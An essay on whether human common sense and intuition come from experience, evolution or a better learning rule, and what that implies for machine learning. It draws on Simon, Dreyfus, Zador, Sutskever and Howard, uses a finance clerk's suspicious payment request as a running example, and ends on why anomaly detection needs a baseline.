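# Whether human common sense comes from training data, and what follows for machine learning

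## What it would mean for common sense to come from training data

Common sense is the everyday knowledge and judgement that people expect of almost any adult, such as knowing that wet clothes dry in the sun or being wary of a stranger who urgently wants your bank details. Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about where it comes from. Some think it comes entirely from accumulated experience. If they are right, a machine should also acquire it, given enough training data (the examples a human or machine learns from). Others think people also need either something innate, such as structure in the brain or feelings about what is good and bad, or a way of learning that machines lack.

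Suppose a clerk in a company's finance department gets a message from the director late on a Friday. He wants €48,000 sent to a new account before the banks close, and asks her to keep it quiet for now. The clerk feels that something is wrong, though she can't yet say what. She rings the director on the number in the staff directory and holds the transfer until he answers.

She has done three separate things. First, she noticed that the message departs from what is normal in her office, where new payees come in through purchasing and the director never handles payments himself. To notice this, she needs a baseline, which is a picture of what is normal in a given setting. A situation that departs from the baseline is an anomaly. Second, she judged that this anomaly matters. Most don't. Last week the director's messages had a new typeface at the bottom, and she ignored it. Third, she stopped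 to check, which takes time and may annoy her boss.

People can notice something and judge it without checking whether they are right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) treat checking a hunch as a separate, effortful operation, which people skip when it is hard or they can't be bothered. They cite a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs ten cents. It costs five, and quick addition exposes the mistake, but about half of the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard made it, as did up to 90% at somewhat less selective universities. So explaining the clerk's uneasy feeling might not explain why she made the phone call.

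### Common sense and intuition

An intuition is a judgement that a person reaches quickly and without steps they can report, such as the clerk's sense that something is fishy. "Intuition" describes how a judgement is reached, while "common sense" describes who can be expected to make it. A chess master who sees a strong move at a glance has an intuition that hardly anyone shares. Someone who works out, slowly and aloud, that thirty shirts on a long enough line dry as fast as five is using common sense without intuition. The clerk's hunch combines common sense, since almost any adult would be wary of secrecy and hurry where money is concerned, with knowledge of how new payees normally come in, which only someone from that office has.

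"Common sense" has had many other meanings. *AI with Common Sense* (Bauer, 2024) separates eight, going back to Aristotle's idea of a faculty that combines the five senses. Two are close to the everyday meaning. One is a stock of knowledge that people pick up by growing up among others, and the other is a kind of judgement between pure intuition and formal reasoning. The computer scientist John McCarthy, who brought the term into AI in 1958, used it more narrowly. He said a program had common sense if it could deduce for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it was told and what it already knew. A program could meet that standard and still pay the €48,000 if nobody had given it the premise that directors don't write such messages.

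CSSLab's *Commonsensicality* describes a study in which Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts tried to measure how widely common sense is shared, using ratings from 2,046 people. Whiting told Knowledge at Wharton that each person's idea of common sense "may be uniquely their own". That makes "almost any adult" an idealisation, though it is probably more accurate for drying clothes than for office manners.

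Intuition seems at first the easier of the two to attribute to experience, though the clerk's case doesn't fit neatly. Kahneman and Klein adopt the economist Herbert Simon's definition of skilled intuition, in which a cue in the situation gives an expert access to something in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," Simon wrote. But the clerk may have handled thousands of honest payments and never a fraudulent one. She would then have no remembered fraud to recognise, and would notice only that the message doesn't match anything she remembers. She may also be wrong. Kahneman and Klein stress that a mistaken intuition feels no different from a sound one, and they cite the psychologist James Shanteau's observation that auditors who are expert with hard figures may do much less well with signs of fraud.

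### The parts of a learner

It helps to divide any learner into data, an objective, a learning rule, and inductive bias. The objective is whatever the learner gets better at. The learning rule is the procedure by which each example changes the learner. Inductive bias is anything in the learner, other than the data, that makes it favour some conclusions over others.

Inductive bias is the least familiar of these and the one on which most of the dispute turns. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador explains it with a puzzle in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). What comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? Nearly everyone answers 10. But take the formula

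$$f(x) = 2x + \tfrac{4}{3}(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)(x-4)$$

For x = 1, 2, 3 and 4 the long product is zero, so the formula gives 2, 4, 6 and 8. For x = 5 it gives 42. Replacing 4/3 with any other number changes the fifth value but not the first four, so the data don't determine what comes next. A learner that prefers straight lines gets 10, but that preference must come from something other than the four known values. Zador also cites a theorem that no learning method does well on every possible dataset.

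The clerk is in the same position. Her past payments fit both the rule "pay whatever the director asks for" and the rule "pay what the director asks for once purchasing has sent the form", because until Friday the form always came. She can't tell from her records which rule to apply to the new case.

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, has the same four parts. In Quanta Magazine's *Will AI Ever Have Common Sense?* (2024), the computer scientist Yejin Choi describes how companies build one. The data is a vast amount of text from the internet. The objective is to give a high probability to the word that actually comes next. The learning rule goes through the network's weights, the hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output, and works out for each one which way to move it so that the probability of the correct word rises. For a single weight *w*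 a simple version is

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial w}$$

where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct word and *η* is a small step size. Training is the repetition of this step over the data. Pretraining is the first and most general stage, on a very large body of text, images or video; in the later stage that Choi describes, people rate the model's answers and the weights shift towards answers that people like. The inductive bias lies mainly in the design of the network. In networks for images, for example, engineers often build in the assumption that a cat in the left corner of a picture is the same sort of thing as a cat in the right corner, so that the network needn't learn this separately for every position.

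Only the clerk's data is easy to identify, since it is everything she has seen, heard and done. Nobody can say with confidence what her brain's objective is. Choi thinks it is probably not predicting the next word, because people remember the gist of a conversation rather than its wording, and because even babies run small experiments on whatever puzzles them.

A learner's distribution is the range of situations it meets and how often each occurs. A situation unlike those it was trained on is out-of-distribution, which is different from being an anomaly. A fraud investigator at a bank may see ten fake directors a week, so the Friday message is well within her distribution, though it is still an anomaly against the baseline of the clerk's office. If the company sends the clerk to a new subsidiary abroad, almost everything there is out-of-distribution for her, and for the first few weeks she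 has hardly any baseline for judging whether one payment is odder than another.

Choi gives an example, from the time of GPT-4, of why this matters for machines. She asked ChatGPT how long thirty garments would take to dry in the sun if five took five hours, and it answered thirty hours. The error disappeared after it became famous, came back when she reworded the question, and disappeared again within a month or two. Then she asked about a shirt that dries in three hours and trousers that dry in five, and ChatGPT went back to multiplying. A person who has understood drying doesn't need each variant corrected. (Those models are now old, and the example is no guide to what current ones can do.)

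### The reduction claim in three strengths

The reduction claim is that a person's experience fully explains their common sense and intuition. People defend versions of it that differ considerably in strength.

The *lifetime version* is the strongest, and holds that experience since birth is enough. On this view, the clerk's suspicion came entirely from things that happened to her, in the office or before it. The view still has to allow her some inborn structure. The philosopher Cameron Buckner points out in *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning* (2023) that a mind without any would learn no more from its surroundings than a slab of mineral does, and that even the behaviourists, the psychologists most hostile to inborn ideas, took reflexes, needs and senses for granted. A defensible lifetime version allows her senses, a memory and some general capacity to learn, but denies that she was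 born knowing anything about deceit, danger or other people.

On the *evolutionary version*, experience is enough when combined with what evolution has fixed. *5 myths about learning and innateness* (Marcus, 2022) gives a good example. An animal that falls ill soon after tasting something will avoid that taste for a very long time. It learns which taste to avoid from what it ate, but its readiness to blame the taste is inherited.

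Zador describes an inner loop, in which an individual learns during its life, nested in an outer loop, in which evolution adjusts what individuals are born with according to how many offspring they leave. Both loops extract regularities from the world. Zador suggests that supervised learning, in which a network trains on examples labeled with the right answers, might as well be called "supervised evolution", because an artificial network has to do what both loops do.

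If evolution also counts as "training data", nothing could count against the reduction claim. The clerk's distrust of urgent requests would come from data whether she learned it at work or was born with a readiness for it. Marcus complains of people who stretch "learning" in this way, one of whom told him that the structure of the hand was learned. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025), a paper on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's claim that most concepts are inborn, reconstructs a narrower account of learning from his work. On this account, data must bear on the content of what someone learns, in a way that psychology can explain. A bump on the head that caused a new belief wouldn't count as learning. Natural selection is a harder case because it does respond to regularities in the world. But the reduction claim was about the clerk's own experiences, and she never had those of her ancestors.

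The label also hides a large difference in how much information is passed on. Zador calculates that the human genome, at about three billion letters, can hold no more than about one gigabyte. The brain has some 10¹⁴ connections, and specifying the target of each would take about 37 bits, or 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits in all, which is several hundred thousand times what the genome can hold. Evolution can therefore pass on rules for wiring a brain, but not the finished wiring, let alone a record of ancestral cases. By contrast, an engineer who adapts a pretrained network to a new task usually passes on most or all of its weights.

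So the evolutionary version is a definite claim only when its defenders say what evolution fixed and how specific it is. A general-purpose memory, which stores anything, is at one extreme. A mechanism that responds only to flies and only by shooting out a tongue (Buckner's example) is at the other. An inborn sensitivity to cheating, if it exists, would lie somewhere between. These proposals lead to different predictions about newborns and about how much data a machine would need.

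The *partial version* is the weakest. It holds that common sense requires experience but also depends on something else. Of the four parts, this is usually the objective or the learning rule. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from November 2025, Patel asked the AI researcher whether the human counterpart of pretraining might be childhood or evolution. Sutskever saw similarities to both, but also large differences. He recalled reading about a man whose brain damage had removed his emotions. The man still spoke well and solved puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions act as a value function, which in reinforcement learning is a learned estimate of how well things will go from the present situation, except that in people evolution has hardcoded an important part of it. For the clerk, that part would make the odd message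 feel bad, whereas the new typeface merely looked different.

Emotions shaped by evolution arguably belong under the evolutionary version, and the border between the two is blurred. In practice, they differ in whether more data could do the same job. Sutskever was unsure whether a system that got everything out of its pretraining would pick up the equivalent of emotions there.

### What different kinds of evidence could show

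Studies of adults at work can trace a hunch to the cues behind it and show that people without the relevant experience don't have the hunch. This supports the partial version, which nearly everyone already accepts. It can't establish the lifetime version, because every adult studied also inherited a human genome, which may have contributed to the hunch. Patients with brain damage are more informative here, since they may keep their knowledge but lose something else.

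To test the lifetime version directly, researchers need subjects that lack the relevant experience. Some study infants, and others use controlled rearing, in which they raise an animal from birth and choose everything it sees. If an ability appears before the experience that was supposed to teach it, the lifetime version is false for that ability. An ability's absence at birth is weaker evidence for the lifetime version, because the ability may mature later without any teaching, as teeth do. Findings about how a chick understands objects also may not apply to how a clerk understands her director.

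Models trained on recordings of a child's life get some of the child's experience without what the child inherits. If such a model acquired common sense, that would show that the data contains enough for at least one learner with a known and fairly weak inductive bias. This would support the claim that common sense comes from experience within a lifetime, even if children learn it differently. Failure would be hard to interpret, because the inductive bias might be too weak, the learning rule might be poor, or the recordings might leave out too much of what a child gets from touching things and moving about.

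Tests of current AI models mostly measure what machines can now do. These models have read far more than any person could, so a good score is little evidence about whether a human amount of experience would be enough to learn common sense. Observing AI systems in actual use can also show whether a system that detects an anomaly then stops, which test questions usually don't cover.

### Two questions that are easy to run together

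Where human judgement comes from is a separate question from whether machines now have it. *Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence* (2024) notes that the dispute over inborn knowledge was historically about human and animal minds, and has only recently extended to building artificial ones. People often treat evidence about machines as if it settled the question about humans. Some see a chatbot handle everyday situations well and conclude that people, too, must be nothing but their training data, while others find a silly mistake and conclude that people must have inborn knowledge.

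Neither inference works. A machine might reach sound judgement in a way no child does. Choi finds it striking that language models speak so well after bypassing the normal human way of learning. Conversely, the lifetime version could be entirely true of people while machines with far more data still fell short, because their learning rule made poorer use of it. Sutskever took a similar view in 2025, when he told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He noted that a fifteen-year-old has had a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows less, but knows it more deeply.

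The questions are connected in one way. Buckner proposes building some machines with inborn abstract knowledge and others with only general capacities to learn, then seeing which are more successful or more human-like. If a machine without any built-in notion of deceit came to treat the Friday message as the clerk does, after roughly the same experience, that would refute the argument that such a notion must be inborn because experience could never supply it, though it might still be inborn in her.

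## Arguments about what experience alone can teach

Much of the dispute about common sense rests on general arguments about what a learner could get from its data. Herbert Simon, whose definition of intuition Kahneman and Klein adopted, gave the best-known argument for experience.

### Intuition as recognition

In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), Simon imagines an expert cook in Singapore telling two friends about a new recipe. They ask how long the dish should stay in the oven. She answers at once, then adds that she has no systematic rules for such things and just uses her intuition, which is all a matter of experience. Simon thinks she has stated the correct theory. His reasoning is roughly this:

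1. An intuition is a fast answer whose steps the person can't describe.
2. Recognition is also fast, and its steps are also hidden. You recognise a friend in the street, but you couldn't list her features well enough for a stranger to pick her out.
3. What people recognise depends on what training and experience have put into their memory.
4. So intuition is recognition, and it comes from experience.

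Simon also describes how recognition might work, based on programs that already did it. These programs consist of rules called productions, each of which pairs a condition with an action. For example, one production might retrieve a diagnosis when a patient has certain symptoms, and another might retrieve the outlook and treatments for that diagnosis. An expert has a great many productions, and Simon compares the whole set to an indexed encyclopedia. He accepts that experts also analyse, as chess masters do a good deal in tournaments. But a master playing many weaker opponents at once hardly looks ahead and moves mostly by recognising weaknesses in their positions. Simon says this rapid play is only a little worse than tournament play.

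The best reply is that steps 1 and 2 show only that the two processes are similar, but the conclusion requires them to be the same. A wave of disgust is also fast and hard to explain, and it needn't involve remembering anything. Simon's programs don't prove the conclusion either, because a working program shows only that a process is sufficient for a task (as he says himself), and people may use a different one.

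Step 3 of Simon's account also doesn't explain why secrecy and hurry stood out in the clerk's Friday message. The message also had a time, a length, a typeface, an account number and a tone, and any of these could have become the condition of a production. If an inherited readiness made secrecy and hurry stand out, Simon's theory fits the evolutionary version of the reduction claim just as well as the lifetime version. Recognition also gives sound answers only where the cues are reliable and the person has had a chance to learn them.

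### A background that nobody can write down

In the AI of Simon's day, programmers wrote most of the rules by hand. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that such rules would never produce common sense. People act sensibly, he thought, because they see what matters in a situation, and what matters depends on a background of habits and bodily skills, such as knowing how close to stand to someone you're talking to. In his view, that background isn't a store of facts. If you tried to write it out as facts, you would need rules for when each fact applies, then rules for when those rules apply, and so on without end.

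William Hasselberger makes a similar argument in The New Atlantis' *Can Machines Have Common Sense?* (2021), using his coffee mug as an example. He knows that it would break if he dropped it out of the window, that it would make a poor birthday present for his wife, and that it played no part in the French Revolution. He had never thought most of these things before he wrote them down. When a gust of wind lifts his papers, all that matters about the mug is that it can hold them down, and a database could contain every fact on the list without identifying that one as relevant.

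This is a strong argument against written rules, but a much weaker one against networks that learn, because nobody has to write the background down for them. Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher, also had reason to think that a network would acquire this background. He built ULMFiT, an early language model pretrained on Wikipedia, and explains the idea behind it in *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?* (2026), a podcast interview with Tim Scarfe. To continue a sentence about something that the US president vetoed in 1956, a model must have learned who the president was. To do well on many such sentences, it must also have learned that there are presidents, and therefore leaders, groups with hierarchies, people, and objects. Howard hypothesised that a network can't get good at predicting the next word without building these layers of abstraction somewhere inside itself. Scarfe thought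 that such models have only superficial knowledge, though he called how well they generalise "miraculous".

Only the part of Dreyfus's argument about bodies and needs survives. When neural networks came back into fashion, he accepted that they avoided having to write everything out. But he thought a network would generalise in ways we find bizarre unless it found the same things similar that we do, and that this would take something like a human body with human needs. This is a claim about inductive bias. Hasselberger adds that people know what guilt and betrayal are from the inside, because these affect their own lives, and he quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that "computers don't give a damn".

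Some of Hasselberger's evidence is out of date. In 2021 he called it a real problem for AI to work out what "it" refers to in "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", but current language models do this easily. He could answer that they have only learned how people who care about things talk. That may be true, but then his argument no longer gives us reason to expect a machine to get things wrong, at least where people have written a lot about similar situations.

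Neither philosopher argues that people are born with knowledge of the world. Hasselberger says that people acquire their concepts through upbringing, language and experience of life, all rooted in their physical and emotional nature. Someone who holds the partial version could agree with nearly all of this. Both philosophers disagree with people who think that any learner would learn the same thing from the same experience.

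### Rare cases that add up

In *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (2017), a book extract published in Nautilus, the computer scientist Hector Levesque discusses situations that hardly anyone has met or written about. Engineers often start with the most common cases, then handle less common ones, and stop when they have covered, say, 99.9%. This works for learning to walk, where you begin on hard ground and move on to sand and ice. But it fails when a distribution has a long tail, where some events are extremely rare individually but significant taken together.

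Levesque illustrates this with an imaginary collection of a trillion numbers. Somebody who knows nothing about it tries to estimate the average by drawing numbers at random. The first ten are 2, 1, 1, 54, 2, 1, 3, 1, 934 and 1. Most later draws look much the same, but once in a long while a far larger number turns up:

| Numbers drawn | Largest so far | Average so far |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 934 | 100 |
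| about 1,000 | 1 million | about 1,000 |
| about 1 million | 10 billion | about 10,000 |
| just over 1 billion | 100 trillion | about 100,000 |

The true average is 100,000. Someone who stopped after a billion draws would have estimated it at 10,000, with seemingly overwhelming evidence. Levesque then treats each number as the deaths a new technology would cause in one simulated year, where the problem it is meant to solve kills 36,000 people a year. After a billion simulated years the technology looks like a great improvement, but the deaths in the next year make it look like a disaster.

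The argument is that a learner whose expertise comes only from sampling may never see some events that matter a great deal overall, and so will be unprepared for them. This counts against the reduction claim only if people are prepared for such events.

Levesque's rare numbers matter because they are huge. In everyday life, rare cases often matter because there are so many kinds of them. A formula called the Good-Turing estimate measures this. (The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.) Sort all the cases so far into kinds. If there are *N* cases, and *N*₁ of the kinds have turned up exactly once, then

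$$P(\text{the next case is of an unseen kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

In Levesque's first ten numbers, 1 appears five times, 2 appears twice, and 3, 54 and 934 appear once each. Since three of the ten draws are numbers seen only once, the chance that the eleventh number will be new is about 3/10.

To see why this works, take any one of the ten and pretend that it came last. It would have been a surprise only if its value didn't appear among the other nine, and that is true of exactly three of them. More formally, if kind *i* has probability *pᵢ*, the expected value of *N*₁/*N* is

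$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}$$

which is exactly the chance that the *N*th case is of a kind that the first *N* − 1 didn't include. With many cases, one more makes little difference.

Suppose the clerk has handled 5,000 payment requests, and 100 of them were the only one of their kind, such as a refund to a dead supplier's estate. The estimated chance that her next request will be of a new kind is 100/5,000, or 2%. If she handles 25 requests a day, she should expect a kind she has never seen about every other day, even after 200 days in the job. Any one of these kinds might not come up again for years.

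The estimate assumes that tomorrow's requests come from the same distribution as yesterday's, which stops being true once a fraudster studies the company. It also depends on how finely you sort requests into kinds. The chance of seeing a new kind is 100% if any difference between two requests makes them different kinds, and zero if they all count as "someone wants money".

This suggests the best reply to Levesque. The clerk had never dealt with a secret transfer for the director before the Friday message, but she had often met people who were in a hurry and didn't want others to know what they were doing. A learner that describes situations in useful terms can deal with a case it has never seen, because the parts are familiar. The long tail is therefore a problem only for a learner that counts whole cases.

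People also see far fewer cases than a large language model does in training, so the tail should be a worse problem for them. If the clerk copes anyway, it can't be because she has seen everything. She must generalise well, and Levesque's argument doesn't tell us where that ability comes from. (Developers of self-driving cars, who can collect far more driving than any person does, have the same problem with rare events.)

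### How much evolution can pass on

One possible source is inheritance. Zador argues for this, and his case has four steps:

1. Many animals are competent too soon after birth to have learned it. A colt can walk within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt.
2. So their brains must start with a good deal of structure that experience didn't supply.
3. They inherit this structure through the genome, which is far too small to list a large brain's connections one by one.
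4. So what they inherit is a compressed set of rules for wiring a brain, which also lets them learn quickly.

Step 3 rests on Zador's comparison between genome and brain, in which each connection took 37 bits to list. That figure is log₂(10¹¹), because a brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and the list has to name one of them as the target. On the other side, DNA has four letters, so each letter carries two bits, and the whole genome holds about three quarters of a gigabyte. The list is therefore

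$$\frac{10^{14}\times 37}{3\times10^{9}\times 2} \approx 600{,}000$$

times as long as the genome can hold.

A small animal's genome can be large enough to hold its full wiring diagram. *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Koulakov, Shuvaev et al., 2022), which Zador co-wrote, compares the human cortex with the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. A table with an entry for every pair of the worm's neurons has 302², or about 91,000, entries. The worm's genome holds some 200 million bits, so at one bit per entry it could contain the table about 2,000 times over. The human genome is too small to list the cortex's connections, so it can contain only rules for forming them.

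A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire up a grid of any size, but it doesn't contain anything as specific as a rat's fear of the smell of foxes, and it isn't obvious that specific knowledge can survive so much compression. Koulakov and colleagues tested this with artificial networks. They trained a large network on a task, then trained a much smaller network, standing in for the genome, to take the labels of any two neurons in the large network and output the strength of the connection between them. They used the small network's outputs to build a new large network, trained that one further, fitted the small network to it again, and repeated the cycle. They wanted a large network that performs well as soon as it is built from the small network's outputs, before any training of its own.

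The first task was to read handwritten digits. The large network had about 600,000 weights and got 98% right after ordinary training. A small network with 322 times fewer parameters produced a large network that got 94% right with no training. With 1,038 times fewer parameters, accuracy was 79%, compared with 10% for guessing. On the harder task of classifying colour photographs of things like cats and aeroplanes, a small network with 92 times fewer parameters gave 76%, against 89% for the fully trained network.

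For common sense, it matters more whether an inheritance helps with new tasks. The digit readers' inheritance didn't help a network learn to tell shirts from shoes, and even slowed it down somewhat, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. Koulakov and colleagues report that the compressed structure from the photographs did help with new tasks. They suggest that the digit problem was too simple to force the network to learn anything general. The photograph result is encouraging for Zador, but compression by a factor of 92 or 322 is far less than 600,000. Koulakov and colleagues also used ordinary network training as the "evolution" in these experiments because it is efficient, and they don't offer it as a detailed model of natural selection.

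The best reply to Zador is that the arithmetic gives only an upper limit on how much the genome could encode. One per cent of the genome's capacity is about 7.5 megabytes, enough for the text of two long novels. That leaves room for an inborn sensitivity to cheating and plenty of other specific things, but it isn't evidence that any of them exist. That evidence has to come from newborns. Zador's examples are mostly of walking, hunting, burrowing and reacting to smells, which are very different from company payments. He also calls humans an outlier, since we spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal.

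Zador doesn't draw a sharp line between the innate and the learned. When a young rat first explores outside the nest, certain cells in its brain come to respond to particular places and together form a map. The tendency to form such maps is inborn, but the content of each map depends on where the rat is. Similarly, the clerk might have inherited a readiness to build up a picture of what is normal wherever she works, and learned everything in that picture.

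### Learning better from less

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, doubts that inheritance of this kind explains enough. In the November 2025 interview with Patel, he argued as follows:

1. People learn from much less data than AI models do, and what they learn is more robust.
2. In seeing, hearing and moving, evolution may explain the difference, because our ancestors needed these skills for many millions of years.
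3. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and those hardly existed until recently.
4. So people may not owe their advantage mainly to inherited knowledge. They may simply have a better way of learning.

Sutskever gave Patel the example of two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Both men expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks AI models resemble the first, only more so. He also described asking a model to fix a bug. The model apologises and introduces a second bug, and when the user points that out, it apologises again and brings back the first.

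Sutskever's argument is about learning, so high scores alone don't refute it. In 2025 Patel already took it for granted that models were better than the average person at language, mathematics and programming. A model that has since improved at mathematics counts against Sutskever's argument only if it improved with roughly a human amount of practice.

The step from 3 to 4 is the weakest. Mathematics is recent, but people may do it with very old abilities, such as a sense of space and of quantity. Zador similarly suggests that language and reason may be fairly easy to add once the older parts of the brain are in place, since modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago. If that is right, evolution could have helped people do algebra without any of our ancestors doing algebra.

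"Better learning" would also be an inheritance, because nobody learns their first learning rule. If people have a better one, they were born with it or with whatever it develops from, and a general rule for changing connections would take up very little of the genome. Sutskever and Zador can therefore agree that evolution matters but differ over how much of what it passed on is knowledge about the world and how much is a method for acquiring it. A defender of the lifetime version could accept a better inborn method, since that version already allows for a general capacity to learn, but could not accept inborn knowledge of deceit. In either case, engineers would find more data alone a slow remedy.

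Sutskever was hesitant about what the method might be. He said that he had opinions he couldn't discuss freely, and mentioned that human neurons might do more computing than people think, which would make it harder to copy. What he did discuss at some length was the value function. In reinforcement learning, a system that works without one may take thousands of steps before anyone grades the result, and it learns nothing until then. With a value function, it has a running estimate to learn from:

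$$V(s) = E[\text{total future reward} \mid \text{present situation } s]$$

Suppose a chess player's *V* is her chance of winning, and it drops from 0.6 to 0.3 when she loses a piece. She can tell that she has made a mistake before the game ends. Sutskever suggests that emotions give people a similar early signal. A teenager learning to drive can sense how badly it is going from the first minute, without a teacher grading each turn, and can drive after about ten hours. In the clerk's case, a bad feeling on Friday afternoon would give the feedback that would otherwise come from an audit three weeks later.

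He thinks emotions can do this because they are simple, so they still work in a world very unlike the one they evolved in. They also go wrong, as hunger does when food is everywhere. His evidence is the one patient with brain damage. But he also believes that anything you can do with a value function you can do without one, only more slowly. So emotions might explain part of why people learn quickly, but he regards poor generalisation as the more fundamental problem.

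### Inside and outside the training data

Howard made a more sweeping claim in the podcast with Scarfe, released in March 2026, when he said that language models can't really extrapolate outside their training distribution. He had once bet that predicting text would give a network an understanding of the world, and that had proved largely right. But his research often takes him to the edge of what anyone has written about, and several times a day, he said, he sees a model go from incredibly clever to "worse than stupid", as though it no longer understood the most basic facts about the world. He then softened the claim to "it can do it, but it won't do it well".

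He compared this to fitting a curve to data. The curve stays close to the trend where there are data points and swings far from it beyond them. Zador's number puzzle shows the effect. The formula that gives 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 42 stays within 1.4 of the straight line 2*x* everywhere between the first point and the fourth. At *x* = 10, where the line gives 20, the formula gives 4,052.

But the straight line fits the same four points and doesn't veer off sharply beyond them. How a learner performs outside its data depends on its inductive bias and on whether that bias suits the world. So the comparison shows how a model could fail outside its data, but not that every model of this type must.

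Howard also said that the training data is so large, and people can combine its parts in so many ways, that nobody yet knows the limits of working inside it. His example was a compiler (a program that turns code into instructions a machine can run) that Anthropic's model Claude had written. According to Howard, Anthropic called this original work because Claude had no access to any compiler's source code while writing it. Howard replied that well-known compilers appeared many times in the training data, and that Claude had in effect translated them into another programming language.

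Readers debated the interview in a LessWrong thread called *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*. One commenter thought the compiler reply conceded too much. If "inside the training data" covers everything anyone has written, plus whatever a model can make by recombining it, the commenter argued, it is unclear what is left outside. Saying after a failure that the model must have strayed outside the data explains nothing unless you can predict the failures. In this commenter's experience, models mostly fail because they are given too little information about the task, and they do much better after a long and detailed briefing.

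Another commenter denied that there is a sharp boundary, and argued that anything more than a lookup table has to extend what it has learned to new cases. Even changing the tense of a memorised sentence is a small invention. On this view, models extrapolate less far than some people do, but further than they used to.

A third objection was that when situations have enough features, everything is extrapolation. Suppose the clerk compares a new payment with 1,000 earlier ones on a single feature, such as the amount. The new amount is equally likely to take any of 1,001 places in the ranking, so it falls between the smallest and the largest so far with probability 999/1,001. With 1,000 independent features, the chance that it stays within the earlier range on all of them is

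$$\left(\frac{999}{1001}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.14$$

By this standard 86% of perfectly ordinary payments are outside her experience, and being outside no longer tells her anything.

I think these replies refute the idea of a sharp boundary around the training data, but not a weaker version of Howard's claim. Performance may still fall as situations become less like the training data, and it may fall faster for models than for people. The participants couldn't settle this because both sides were mostly reporting their own experience with the models of early 2026.

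It is also unclear how well people go beyond what they already know. One commenter pointed out that several groups often solve an old problem at almost the same time. A solution might need five ideas, and once other people have published four of them, the last step is small. People also tend to move beyond what they know in small steps, testing each one and learning from it before they take the next. Another commenter replied, in effect, that these steps add up to a great deal, since humans got from the Stone Age to microchips without anyone giving them new training data. But humans made new data for themselves by trying things and seeing what happened. A model that has finished training can do this only within a single task, unless someone trains it again.

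One participant suggested testing small, deliberate departures from familiar material instead of arguing about great inventions, and mentioned puzzles used by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and her collaborators. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to? Most people say *ijl*. The experimenter then shuffles the alphabet, shows the new order, and asks the same sort of question. Earlier language models did worse on these versions. The experimenter decides beforehand how far to depart from the familiar alphabet, so nobody can change what counts as a departure after seeing the answers.

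## Why recognising an abnormal situation requires a baseline

In the shuffled-alphabet puzzle, the experimenter shows the new order before asking the question. Without that order, nobody could tell whether *ijl* was a sensible answer, because the order determines which letter comes next. A situation is also abnormal only relative to a baseline, but in daily life nobody provides that baseline in advance.

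Suppose the clerk's firm makes pumps, and a friend of hers does the same job at a company that buys small businesses. Both get the same Friday message. At the friend's company, directors often have to secure a deal before the weekend, the seller is nearly always a new payee, and everyone keeps quiet until the papers are signed. Of the friend's last 5,000 requests, 300 looked like this one, while none of the clerk's last 5,000 did. The two messages are identical, so nothing in the message itself makes it abnormal.

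The statistician Grubbs made this comparison part of his definition of an anomaly in 1969. Wu, Wang and colleagues quote him in *ICAD-LLM* as saying that an anomaly appears to "deviate markedly from other members of the sample". The group you compare a case with is its reference class, and every case belongs to many. Each month the clerk makes several payments of over €40,000, so the Friday request is unremarkable among large payments. It is also unremarkable among Friday payments, because the weekly run goes out that afternoon. But it is the first payment the director has ever requested himself.

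She can't tell from her records which comparison to make. She can't use the narrowest class of requests, because she has received only one secret request from the director for €48,000 late on a Friday and has nothing to compare it with.

### What a newcomer lacks

Now suppose an accountant with twenty years' experience elsewhere starts at the pump maker. She knows far more about fraud than the clerk does, but she doesn't know that new payees come in through purchasing. How quickly can she find out what is normal? If some kind of request makes up a share *q* of the firm's honest business, the chance that none of her first *n* requests is of that kind is

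$$(1-q)^n$$

A new employee handles 25 requests on her first day. A kind of request that makes up 11% of the firm's normal business has about a 5% chance of not appearing among them, so a kind she hasn't seen by the evening could easily make up a tenth of that business. After 5,000 requests, the share with the same 5% chance of not appearing is 0.06%, so if she still hasn't seen a secret transfer, that is some evidence that such transfers aren't normal at the firm.

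Her general knowledge gives her a baseline drawn from most offices. It is useful because secrecy and hurry are usually suspicious there, but it leads to two kinds of mistake. At the company that buys businesses, she would flag honest deals several times a week. At the pump maker, she might approve a polite, unhurried request for a new payee even though the request had skipped purchasing, which the clerk would have noticed at once.

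A language model that a firm starts using to process its payments may have been trained on more text about invoice fraud than any accountant has read, but text from the internet is unlikely to include the names of the people who approve payees at that firm.

### Why "flag whatever is improbable" fails

An obvious way to detect anomalies is to learn how probable each situation is and flag the improbable ones. For continuous quantities, such as brightness, any exact value has probability zero, so engineers instead use probability density, the probability per unit of length, area or volume around a point. They then flag points where the density is low.

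This can go badly wrong when situations have many features. Take 1,000 independent features, each measured so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, and each following the usual bell curve. This is a 1,000-dimensional standard Gaussian. Its density at a point *x* is proportional to

$$e^{-\lVert x\rVert^2/2}$$

where ‖*x*‖ is the distance from the centre. The density is therefore highest at the centre, where every feature is exactly average. But the squared distance of a random sample is the sum of 1,000 squared features, each of which averages 1. The sum comes to about 1,000, so the distance is about √1000, or 31.6. About 95% of samples lie between 30.2 and 33.0 from the centre.

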